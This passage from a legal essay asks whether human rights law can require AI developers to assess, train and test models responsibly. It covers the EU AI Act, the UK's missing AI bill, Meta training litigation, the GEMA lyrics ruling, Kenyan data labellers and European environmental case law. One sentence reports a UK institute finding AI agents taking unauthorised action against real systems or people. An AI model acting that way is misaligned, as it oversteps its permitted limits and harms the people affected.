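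Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of a model's output. Under the 2022 draft, she could have cited a right to human review and asked why her country's law did not provide it. Under the final treaty, she must argue from the general duty to provide effective remedies, and her government can answer that another remedy is enough. She cannot take that disagreement to an international court under the treaty, because it has no procedure for individual complaints and leaves monitoring to a conference of government representatives.

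It is difficult to establish who wanted these changes because the negotiators met in confidence, and the committee's secretariat told Stoyanova in April 2025 that States' positions were not public. Campaigners blamed the involvement of non-member States, particularly the United States. This is plausible, since American companies had the most to lose from direct regulation, but the published documents are not enough to confirm it.

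There were also reasonable arguments for a looser treaty. Experts who studied the idea in 2020 thought that detailed rules might be premature and could obstruct innovation, and that more States would join a treaty that left them some discretion. Premature detail was a fair concern, given how quickly the technology changes. The hope that more States would join has been partly fulfilled, since many have signed but almost none has ratified.

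Stoyanova does not equate general wording with weak obligations, because governments must apply the treaty consistently with human rights law, which may demand a lot of them. Her reading is fair, but it leaves judges and officials to work out later what the negotiators declined to write down. Specific rights in the treaty would have helped the bank's customer from the first day.

### The AI Act's duties for developers

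The AI Act applies directly to developers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must comply wherever it is based. Most of the Act sorts AI systems by their intended uses, but lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets the basic duties for every developer of a general-purpose AI model. The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the authorities on request. It must give businesses that build on the model the information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep documentation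 and inform other businesses, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Apart from the copyright duty, these duties require developers to keep and share information. They resemble the duty in *Vilnes*, where Norway had to ensure that divers could learn about the risks they faced, but most of the information here goes to regulators and business customers. A person harmed by a model can read only the summary of training content, unless the developer chooses to publish more.

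Under Article 51, a model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Each operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A computer performing a billion billion operations every second would need about 116 days to reach the threshold. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power as carrying systemic risk, for instance because a great many businesses use it.

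The presumption is convenient because a developer can count the operations before anyone knows what the model can do, but it is a poor guide to how a model affects people's rights. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the presumption may miss small systems that are deeply embedded in important institutions and catch large ones that hardly anyone uses. They add that better training methods have made computing power a less reliable measure of capability.

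Article 55 imposes four further duties on the developer of a model with systemic risk. It must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

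How far these duties protect human rights depends on what counts as a systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on a model. That effect may result from the model's reach or from its foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because the list includes fundamental rights, Article 55 is the closest EU law comes to requiring developers to test general-purpose models for their effects on human rights. The main obstacle is the requirement that the risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, because a claimant would have to explain why a violation of privacy or equality depends on especially advanced capabilities.

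The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises compliance with all these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion. The duties took effect in August 2025 and the power to fine in August 2026. For models already on the market by August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

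These powers belong to the regulator. A business that builds on a model has a specific right to complain to the AI Office about the developer. An individual can complain to a national authority, but that authority does not supervise compliance with the rules for general-purpose models, and the Act provides no compensation. If the AI Office decides not to act, the individual must rely on data protection law, discrimination law or an ordinary claim for damages.

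In June 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assist judges. Gardhouse and colleagues record that these rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The delay left the duties in Articles 53 and 55 in place. But lawmakers had relied on the high-risk rules for much of the Act's protection of rights, including a requirement that certain deployers assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use a system. Until the high-risk rules apply, that protection depends more on the rules for general-purpose models than lawmakers intended.

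### Fundamental rights in the Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act are short, so the details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission and completed in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

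The Code's chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to treat four risks as systemic: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; helping them carry out cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. The developer must analyse each risk in full, which involves working out how the harm might come about, testing the model for it, and deciding in advance what level of risk is acceptable.

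The Code adds a step before the full analysis of other risks to fundamental rights. The developer must consider what risks its model might pose to rights such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination, and decide whether any is systemic. If it concludes that none is, the Code does not require the full analysis.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus and scores identical job applications lower when the applicant has an Arabic surname. The Code requires the developer to treat the virus advice as a systemic risk, but lets it decide that the surname bias is not one, perhaps because older and smaller models show the same bias. The AI Office could dispute that decision if it learned of it.

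The difference is therefore between kinds of rights. A developer protects the right to life when it prevents its model from helping to spread a disease, and protects free thought and elections when it prevents mass manipulation. Equality, privacy and free expression depend most on the developer's own judgment, and current models are more likely to affect these rights in daily life.

Earlier drafts of the Code required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The March 2025 draft moved it to a list of risks that developers might consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested that this made the protection of rights largely voluntary, contrary to what they had agreed.

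Defenders of the shorter list rely mainly on the Act's definition. They argue that discrimination is not specific to the most advanced models, since a simple program can also discriminate, and that it depends on context. An employer can compare the applicants it rejected with those it hired, but a developer sees only test results. They add that other EU laws already deal with discrimination and personal data, so a longer list would duplicate them and might distract developers from dangers that no other law covers.

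The point about context is good and justifies placing some duties on employers. The argument from the definition is less convincing. Hacker and colleagues ask why manipulation, discrimination or false statements should count as systemic only when the most advanced models cause them, since many other models can also cause them and create widespread disruption. The Code is inconsistent on this, because manipulation is one of its four compulsory risks and older models can manipulate people too. Hacker and colleagues also describe how bias in one popular model can spread to hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. An employer could not see that pattern in its own records, but the developer could test for it.

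AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does too little to ensure that agents' decisions are fair, and does not adequately protect privacy when one agent handles both personal and professional information. They also warn that leaving so much to developers' discretion could weaken the rules. A regulator could answer part of this criticism without new legislation by asking each signatory to explain in writing why it decided that a particular risk to rights was not systemic.

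### The United Kingdom's missing bill

The United Kingdom is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights but not by the AI Act, because it has left the EU. In July 2024 its government promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. The government had not introduced such a bill by 14 September 2026, when a committee of both Houses of Parliament published the results of an inquiry that had lasted more than a year.

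The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the existing law "patchy and confused". The committee mainly criticises the fact that developers can pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to spot or prevent harm. A small recruitment agency, for example, cannot retrain the model it pays for. The committee would place responsibility with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

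British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block the release of any they consider too dangerous, according to UK Parliament's summary of a committee's findings, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The government's AI Security Institute does test models, but it has no statutory powers and relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly's report on one of the committee's hearings, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Regulators told the committee that new powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation.

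The committee's 20 recommendations include an AI Bill that gives full effect to the Framework Convention, a single regulator, and advance approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to carry out due diligence, with duties that depend on their role and how serious the risk is. The committee regards the AI Act as a useful starting point for these duties (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). The committee would also go further than the EU by prohibiting the development, as well as the supply, of very powerful systems that could cause widespread harm and escape human control.

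The committee concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. The EU's Code leaves two of these largely to developers' judgment, so a British law that copied the Code would not satisfy the committee. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country has an approach to AI that is fit for purpose. That seems too harsh on the EU, which at least has a regulator that can withdraw a model from the market.

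The government had two months to reply. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), campaigners and academics complained to the Prime Minister that the 14 November deadline had passed without an answer. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), had sent the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee a *Times* article setting out the government's approach to AI regulation. He wrote in the covering letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The committee's own report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists similar gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to examine or stop models.

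These two parliamentary reports could matter in a human rights case, because a British government that received both within three months could hardly claim that it was unaware of the gaps in its law. In *Öneryıldız*, the experts' report on the rubbish tip at Ümraniye proved that the Turkish authorities knew of the danger. But the committees described a whole field rather than one danger at one site, so a claimant would still have to connect a particular gap to a particular injury.

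The AI Security Institute could supply better evidence. In 2026 it reported 19 occasions, across ten test runs, on which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. If the institute found a specific danger that the State had no power to correct, a claimant would have to challenge the lack of a statute, but could cite the committee's description of what such a statute should contain.

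### Twenty jurisdictions

Like Britain, many States rely on testing that has no legal force. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) searched the original legal texts of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain conduct or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. These jurisdictions all influence how companies use AI, but none has a developer at the technological frontier.

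Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, which suggests broad agreement about what governments should address. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey legally required developers to evaluate their models. Many had set up bodies to study models, but almost none of those bodies could act on their findings. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait until someone misuses a system before they can act.

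The survey excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. California, for example, has a binding law for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. That law addresses catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents, so it would not help the applicant with the Arabic surname. Some of the strictest proposals in the survey come from Kenya and Nigeria, which are still drafting them.

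Some specialists doubt that countries without a leading developer can do much about how companies build models. According to Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht argues that these countries should concentrate on how people use AI, because the United States will not let foreign rules constrain its developers. Specialists also disagree about whether EU rules will change models sold elsewhere. A developer can give European customers extra documents and sell the same model everywhere, which would not help users in Brazil. But safeguards built into the model are expensive to vary by country, so a change that a developer makes for Europe may reach users everywhere.

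A government accused of failing to regulate developers could cite the survey in its defence. The European Court of Human Rights generally allows States more latitude when they have not reached a common position, and 19 of these 20 jurisdictions have no binding duty to evaluate models. At least in Strasbourg, the claimant would have a strong reply, because the survey counts the EU as one jurisdiction, but its 27 member States make up more than half of the Council of Europe's 46. In all 27, a developer that places a model with systemic risk on the market must evaluate it.

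## Could human rights law govern how a model is trained?

Most of the EU's rules for developers apply once a model is on the market. By then the developer has copied people's posts and songs, workers have labelled disturbing material for it, and the model has learned what to say and what to refuse. Some of the people whose data or labour went into the model may already have been harmed, and a court can identify them. But what the model has learned to say rarely harms anyone until people use it. How far human rights law can reach into training depends largely on whether training has already harmed someone and whether a court can identify them.

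### Meta's plan to train on public posts

In June 2024 Meta told its European users that it would soon train its AI models on what they had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. It postponed the plan after regulators objected. The Irish authority that supervises Meta in the EU then asked for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities.

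Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest". To rely on a legitimate interest, the company must have a genuine purpose and need the data for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that purpose. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that developers can rely on this basis, but left regulators to judge each case. It also found that a trained model can itself contain personal data, and counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. A regulator may fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully or, when milder measures are not enough, order it to delete the dataset or even the model.

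Meta revised its plan and announced that training would start on 27 May 2025. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to forbid the training, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. The case concerned only material that adults and institutions had made public. Because the application was urgent, the judges had less than two weeks to decide and needed only to find that the facts were more likely true than not.

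The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant familiar with local habits. The association argued that Meta could use anonymised or artificially generated data instead, and that it had to show a need for each item. The judges found no alternative that was reliable enough, and thought that nobody could justify each item in a dataset of that size.

The harder question was whether users' rights outweighed Meta's interest. The court identified those rights as the right to respect for private life, in the European Convention and the EU Charter, and the Charter's separate right to data protection. It counted in Meta's favour that anyone could already read the posts and find them through a search engine. It counted against Meta that a model may memorise personal details and repeat them to strangers, and that removing anything after training is difficult. The court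 also found that users could not have expected Meta to train on anything they posted before 26 June 2024, the starting date in its original plan.

Meta won largely because of its safeguards. It removed some identifying details from the data and left out minors' accounts. It told users about the plan in the apps and by email and gave them about six weeks to object or make their posts private.

These safeguards do little for people who appear in someone else's posts. If a woman who has never had a Facebook account appears in her sister's public post about a stay in a psychiatric hospital, only the sister can object. The judges acknowledged this gap but, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, considered the interference with such people's rights fairly slight and unlikely to cause them any specific disadvantage.

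The GDPR also generally bans the use of data about health, religion or sexuality. It makes an exception for details that people have clearly made public themselves, which does not cover the woman in the hospital. The judges still held that the ban would not apply until she asked Meta to remove her details. They borrowed this approach from an EU ruling on search engines, and added that Europe could hardly lead in AI if the ban applied literally. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because anyone can look up their own name in a search engine, but this woman has no practical way of discovering that her illness is in a training set.

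The court refused the order on 23 May, and Meta began training four days later. The association could not appeal the urgent ruling to the Federal Court of Justice, but it could still bring full proceedings (Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA*). A Dutch foundation also asked another German court to stop the training. The judges refused in August 2025 because they did not consider the matter urgent.

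Lawyers at Freshfields (2025) found the Cologne ruling convincing, whereas Germany's Federal Data Protection Commissioner called it "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, criticised the judges for relying heavily on a one-page press release that contained no legal reasoning and that the Irish authority had issued the night before the hearing. Pesch's account of the hearing comes from two people who attended, one on the losing side. But the criticism of the press release is fair, even if judges with so little time were always likely to rely on a regulator.

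The court also considered only how training itself affects people. It regarded disinformation and manipulation by the finished model as too uncertain to consider, and said people could sue over them separately. Under that approach, a claimant could not easily stop a company from training a model because of what the model might do later.

### Privacy in data that is already public

The GDPR binds Meta, so the association did not have to show that the European Convention on Human Rights does too. A judge who applies the GDPR must weigh the same right to private life that a claimant would rely on at the European Court of Human Rights. If a European country had no law like the GDPR and a model revealed the woman's illness, she could accuse the State of failing to protect her.

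The European Court of Human Rights has held that people can rely on the right to private life when someone collects and spreads publicly available data about them in bulk. In *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland* (2017), two companies had published the tax details of 1.2 million people, which Finnish law made available to the public. The Court held that Finland could stop the companies without violating their freedom of expression. The judgment would help a government that restricts training on public posts. It would be less useful to a claimant whose government has done nothing, because the Court decided only that Finland was allowed to act.

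Legislation may soon settle the argument in developers' favour. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an article on AI to the GDPR. Member States opposed this in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In October they accepted a version of it, as part of a package that the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presented as a simplification. The new Article 88bis would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI models on the basis of a legitimate interest, without consent (KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026)). It is not yet law, and the European Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027.

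Max Schrems, founder of the privacy group noyb, called the change "a digital expropriation of Europeans" in the group's response, *AI* (2026). The group argues that the text presumes the company's interest prevails, and that it adds no real safeguards because the right to object already exists. But EU governments say they have clarified the need for appropriate safeguards, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

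The article's effect depends largely on whether judges would still have to weigh the developer's interest against the claimants' rights. If it only confirms that developers may rely on a legitimate interest, it would change little, since the Cologne court accepted that in 2025. If it means that the developer normally wins, it would remove most of the protection, and claimants would then have to rely on the Charter itself. The Charter lets the legislature choose a legal basis other than consent, but the Court of Justice can strike down a law that interferes too much with privacy, as it did in 2014 with the EU's rules on storing everyone's phone and internet records.

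### Song lyrics inside a model

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT repeated them almost word for word when users asked for them. OpenAI replied that its models learn patterns and do not store particular texts, and that users were responsible for what they asked the chatbot to write.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI. It held that the weights of OpenAI's models contained the lyrics, so OpenAI had copied them unlawfully in the models as well as in the answers. German law allows people to copy works to analyse them by computer. The court held that this exception covers preparing training data but does not let a developer keep whole songs in the finished model. The ruling was open to appeal.

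Other courts have ruled more favourably for developers. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that an image model's weights were not an unlawful copy of the pictures it learned from, because the weights did not store those pictures. In Hamburg, an appeal court found that a non-profit association had not infringed a photographer's copyright by assembling a dataset for AI training, according to Lutzhöft's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. The German rulings are compatible, because collecting a work for analysis may be lawful even if memorising it is not.

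They also suggest that a developer could reasonably have to remove repeated passages before training. Models tend to memorise text that appears often in their training data, and the lyrics of a hit song appear on thousands of websites. The Cologne judges thought that a detail which appears only once would probably get lost in the mass of data. If so, the people most exposed are those who have been written about on many websites, such as a man whose arrest was in every local paper. Removing the repeated passages would lower the risk for him and for the songwriters.

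Copyright cases also involve a human right. The EU Charter expressly protects intellectual property, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Anheuser-Busch v. Portugal* (2007) that the European Convention's right to property covers it. A songwriter is easy to identify and can lose a licence fee as soon as the developer copies the song, even if no one uses the model. But States have wide latitude in regulating property. A government that let developers train on songs in return for a standard fee would probably respect the right, as long as songwriters could collect it in practice.

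### Data workers in Nairobi

From late 2021, workers at the outsourcing company Sama in Nairobi read descriptions of child abuse, murder and suicide and sorted them into categories to help OpenAI build a filter against such text. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that they took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. That July, four former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament for an inquiry and for laws to protect people in such jobs. They said the work had damaged their mental health and that they had received too little warning and support. Sama said it had offered counselling, and OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

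These workers would have had the same complaint even if OpenAI had abandoned the filter a week later. Both the workers and their employer can also be identified, which avoids two of the main difficulties in a claim about AI.

Kenya has ratified the UN covenant that guarantees just and favourable working conditions, including safe and healthy ones, and its constitution gives every worker a right to fair labour practices. Kenya therefore has to regulate companies like Sama. It could limit the hours that anyone spends on violent material, require proper counselling and send inspectors. The judgment in *Vilnes*, about the North Sea divers, does not bind Kenya, but its reasoning fits these workers well, since they too should be able to find out what a job may do to their health before they take it.

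Low pay and distressing work do not by themselves amount to forced labour. In *Chowdury v. Greece* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found forced labour on a strawberry farm where the employers withheld migrants' wages and used armed guards. Labellers who can resign are in a different position, although a worker with debts and no other job offer may not feel free to leave.

The State's duty reaches Sama more easily than OpenAI, because Kenyan inspectors can enter an office in Nairobi but not one in San Francisco. Kenyan judges have started to close that gap. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed former Facebook content moderators employed by Sama to pursue their claims against Meta itself. A bill introduced in the Kenyan Senate that year would have protected foreign clients from such claims. Its supporters wanted to keep outsourcing jobs in Kenya, a real concern because clients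 can quickly move the work elsewhere. But such a law would leave injured workers without an effective remedy if the local contractor could not pay compensation, and Kenya would then have difficulty defending it.

### May a State decide what a model says?

The State's duty to regulate does not depend on identifying the victims in advance. The UN convention against racial discrimination requires governments to "prohibit and bring to an end" such discrimination by "any persons, group or organization". A model that gives lower scores to job applicants with Arabic surnames harms nobody until it is used, and no one can tell before then which applicants will lose out. A government could still require models sold for recruitment to give the same score to applications that differ only in surname. The developer could choose whether to change the data, the training or the finished product.

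Some governments have gone further and tried to influence models' opinions. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the State. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. His order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. It is much milder than the Chinese rules because it covers only what agencies buy, but it could still affect everyone if developers found it too expensive to train a separate model for the government.

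Freedom of expression includes the right to receive information and ideas. People ask models about politics and history, so a government instruction to hide or favour a view restricts those users' freedom, whatever rights the developer may have. Under the European Convention, the government must show that the restriction is necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as protecting the rights of others. It could show this fairly easily for the recruitment rule, because unfair scores deprive people of jobs and the rule leaves every opinion available. It would find this very hard for a rule about socialism or diversity programmes, because the supposed harm is that readers might be persuaded.

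Rules against discrimination can also go too far. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after it had depicted German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where this made no sense. Google corrected the mistake itself, but a law that required "diverse" pictures could have required the same mistake. Legislators would do better to name the decisions that must be fair, such as hiring and lending, and not regulate how the model depicts history.

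If the State does not regulate training at all, a few companies decide how models discuss politics with hundreds of millions of people. In *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that States must ensure real pluralism in broadcasting, so that powerful groups cannot dominate it. A government could apply that idea to AI without prescribing opinions, by promoting competition or by requiring developers to publish the rules they teach their models.

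### Does commercial training count as research?

The AI Framework Convention and the EU AI Act both exempt some research. Article 3(3) of the Framework Convention excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes models that exist solely for scientific research, so it does not cover a model that a company trains to sell.

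Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The exclusion covers businesses as well as universities, so a company can spend months training its next commercial model, on any scale, largely outside the Act. The main exception is that the company may have to notify the European Commission before training ends if the model will cross the computing threshold. The duty to document training applies only if the company releases the model.

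The Framework Convention is less clear about training. Copying millions of people's posts can interfere with their privacy, so a claimant might argue that it is a "similar activity" to testing and therefore falls outside the exemption for research and development. A government could answer that this reading would leave very little of the exemption, since almost all large-scale training uses personal data. The government's reading seems better, because "testing or similar activities" suggests trying a system out.

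Neither exemption is much of a defence against complaints about posts, songs or working conditions. Article 2(8) requires exempt activities to comply with other EU law, including the GDPR, and the European Convention has no exemption for research. Pesch suggests that developers could lawfully train and test models for research alone to learn how much personal data the models leak, and that courts could insist on seeing the results before allowing a commercial version.

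### Which training choices are easiest to challenge?

A claimant is most likely to succeed by challenging a developer's choice of personal data, at least in Europe, where the law already requires the developer to justify that choice. Before training begins, a regulator can require the developer to leave out a category of posts at little cost. After training, upholding the same complaint may require destroying a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and few judges would order that because the training data included a post about one woman's hospital stay.

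The claim about working conditions is equally strong in principle, but its practical value depends on the country where the developer's contractor recruits workers. A rule against discriminatory scores is easy to defend, though proving a breach will usually require tests on the finished model.

Human rights law is least useful against choices that wrong no particular person during training, such as how large a model to build, how much chemistry to teach it or what tone it takes on politics. A legislature may regulate the first two. A claimant who wanted a court to make the legislature regulate them would have to rely on what the finished model might do, which the Cologne judges considered too uncertain to weigh.

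## Could human rights law require testing before release?

A developer can learn a good deal about what a finished model might do by testing it before release. Few laws outside the EU require such tests. In environmental cases, however, the European Court of Human Rights has long expected governments to study a dangerous activity before they approve it, even when harm is uncertain. A claimant arguing that human rights law requires tests of AI models would start from those cases.

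### Two gold mines and a fireworks display

A company planned to use sodium cyanide to extract gold near Bergama, in western Turkey. The environment ministry approved the mine in 1994, after an impact report and a public meeting. Turkey's highest administrative court cancelled the permit in 1997 because the studies had described dangers to local people, but ministers repeatedly let the mine operate, once through an unpublished decision. In *Taşkın v. Turkey* (2004, reproduced on lagen.nu), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated Article 8 by defying its own courts.

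The judges also said that, before such a decision, the State must carry out studies to predict and evaluate the effects, let the public see the conclusions, and allow the people affected to go to court. It does not need "comprehensive and measurable data" on every aspect of the matter.

A company partly owned by the Romanian State used cyanide to recover gold from old mining waste in Baia Mare. A dam burst in January 2000, and the cyanide reached the Danube. Vasile Tătar, who lived about 100 metres from the plant, believed the pollution had worsened his son's asthma. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the judges found that he had not proved this (French text, Revue générale du droit). They still ruled against Romania, because a serious risk to health was enough to oblige the State to act.

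The technique was new to Romania and nobody knew how it would affect the environment. Officials approved it mainly on the basis of a 1993 study whose authors warned of contamination if the dams collapsed. There was no sign that the officials had discussed the risks described in the study, and they never published its conclusions. At two public meetings, people who asked about the danger got no answer.

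*Zammit Maempel v. Malta* (2011) is more helpful to governments. A family lived 150 metres from a site where local people set off fireworks for two village festivals each year. The European Court of Human Rights repeated that decisions about such activities require "appropriate investigations and studies", and noted that Malta had not produced any impact study. Malta still won, because it had safety regulations, a group of experts, police supervision and compulsory insurance, and the family had known about the fireworks when they bought the house. A missing study is therefore not necessarily a violation when the danger is modest and the State has taken other precautions.

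### Ten licences in the Barents Sea

In June 2016 Norway's petroleum ministry awarded ten licences to thirteen companies to look for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. The environmental organisations Greenpeace Nordic and Young Friends of the Earth asked the Norwegian courts to cancel the licences.

Norway approves petroleum projects in three stages. Parliament opens an area of sea, the ministry licenses companies to explore it, and a company that finds petroleum worth extracting must ask the ministry to approve its plan. The law requires an environmental assessment before the area opens and normally another before extraction, but it doesn't require one before the ministry grants licences.

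The ministry had commissioned 24 studies before Parliament opened the south-eastern part of the sea in 2013. About a third concerned the environment and climate, including polar bears and fishing. The ministry also estimated the emissions from producing oil and gas there, under low and high scenarios. But it did not estimate the emissions from burning the exported fuel, which make up about 95% of the total. It said climate effects could be followed up later.

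Norway's Supreme Court upheld the licences in December 2020 by eleven votes to four. The majority thought the best time to assess the climate impact was just before extraction, because nobody yet knew whether there was any oil. The dissenting judges replied that an assessment is meant to inform the earlier decision, so finishing it before the harm occurs is not enough. Given the uncertainty, they would have accepted a general analysis based on the ministry's scenarios. By the time of the ruling, the companies had handed back all but one of the licences, and they later gave up the last one.

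The organisations took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which decided *Case of Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* in October 2025. The government argued that any link between the exploration licences and harm from climate change was hypothetical. The judges disagreed, because companies explore in order to extract. It did not matter that the companies had found nothing profitable, because the right to information about a danger exists to prevent harm and so applies whether or not the harm follows.

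The judges then set out what Norway should have done. Before a State authorises an activity that may expose people to serious harm from climate change, it must have an "adequate, timely and comprehensive" assessment, made in good faith and based on the best available science. For a petroleum project, the assessment must at least estimate the emissions, including those from burning the fuel at home and abroad. The authorities must also check whether the project is compatible with their climate obligations and consult an informed public "at a time when all options are still open" and when it is still realistic to prevent the pollution at source.

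Norway had not done all this before it granted the licences, and the Court agreed that the process was "not fully comprehensive". Yet the Court found no violation, because Norway could still carry out the missing assessment before any extraction. A licence did not entitle a company to approval of its extraction plan. Until the ministry approved a plan, the company needed permission to sign major contracts or start building.

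The judges were uneasy about one part of this defence, because the ministry could waive the final assessment and had apparently approved several other projects without studying the emissions from burning the fuel. They said widespread waivers would completely undermine the purpose of an assessment. They were reassured by the Norwegian Supreme Court's statement that the authorities must refuse a plan if the climate requires it, and by the government's promise to assess these emissions in future. They also relied on a 2025 ruling in which the EFTA Court told national courts to undo the unlawful effects of a missing assessment. That court interprets European economic law for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

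Heri and Jamali (2025), in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*, criticise the Court for accepting a "fix it later" approach, because by the final stage companies have already located the oil and are ready to extract it. The objection is a good one, because the Norwegian courts and the Strasbourg judges established that the ministry may refuse a plan, but not how likely it is to do so after a company has spent years looking for oil. The ruling became final on 28 January 2026, according to the European Court of Human Rights.

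### Which decision would a claimant challenge?

Suppose a British developer is about to release a general-purpose model that recruiters, clinics and landlords will build on, and nobody has tested how it affects people's rights. The claimants in the Norwegian case had ten licences to challenge. Britain does not license AI models and its regulators cannot block a release, so there is no decision by a minister or official to challenge when the model comes out.

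A claimant could look for a related State decision to challenge. If a public hospital buys the model to sort patients' messages, the purchase is a State decision, and the cases on prior studies apply to it fairly naturally. The Council of Europe reads those cases to mean that a State should assess the risks to human rights before it makes decisions about business activities, such as granting a licence. But a successful challenge to the hospital's purchase would not help job applicants or tenants affected by the model's other uses.

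The claimant could challenge the release itself only by challenging the absence of any procedure for assessing models. Norway's defence supports this challenge, because Norway won on the ground that it could still study the project and refuse it, whereas Britain has no later stage at which it could refuse the model. It would be odd if a State could avoid the duty to study a danger by never requiring anyone to ask permission. *Öneryıldız*, the case about the rubbish tip, also requires States to have rules on licensing dangerous industrial activities.

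The British government would reply that the Norwegian judgment requires an assessment before "authorising" an activity, and that Britain has authorised nothing. The Court also worded that duty specifically for climate change, and none of these four cases obliged a State to create a licence for a new kind of product. The government could add that Britain has other protections, such as equality and data protection law, much as Malta had inspectors and insurance. A court would probably accept that answer if the likely harm was modest, but should be much less willing to if tests of similar models had already revealed a danger to life.

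The claimant would also need evidence that the danger was serious enough to affect private life, and the missing test might have provided that evidence. The villagers near Bergama could cite an existing impact report. In the Romanian case, the judges relied partly on studies that the government handed over only after the case had begun. For an AI model, published tests of similar models may be the best substitute.

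### What can an assessment predict, and when is it too late?

Norway's ministry estimated production in an area where nobody knew whether there was any oil. A developer could assess a model with no fixed use in much the same way. It could pick the most likely and most sensitive uses, such as recruitment and medical advice, estimate how many people each would affect, and test for the main ways each could go wrong. It could not cover uses that nobody has thought of, but *Taşkın* does not require complete data, and *Tătar* suggests that the novelty of a technology does not excuse a poor assessment.

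The Court's requirement that Norway count fuel burned abroad would also help the claimant. That fuel was the largest source of harm, and Norway could not leave it out just because foreign customers would burn it. By the same reasoning, an assessment of a model should include what deployers will foreseeably do with it.

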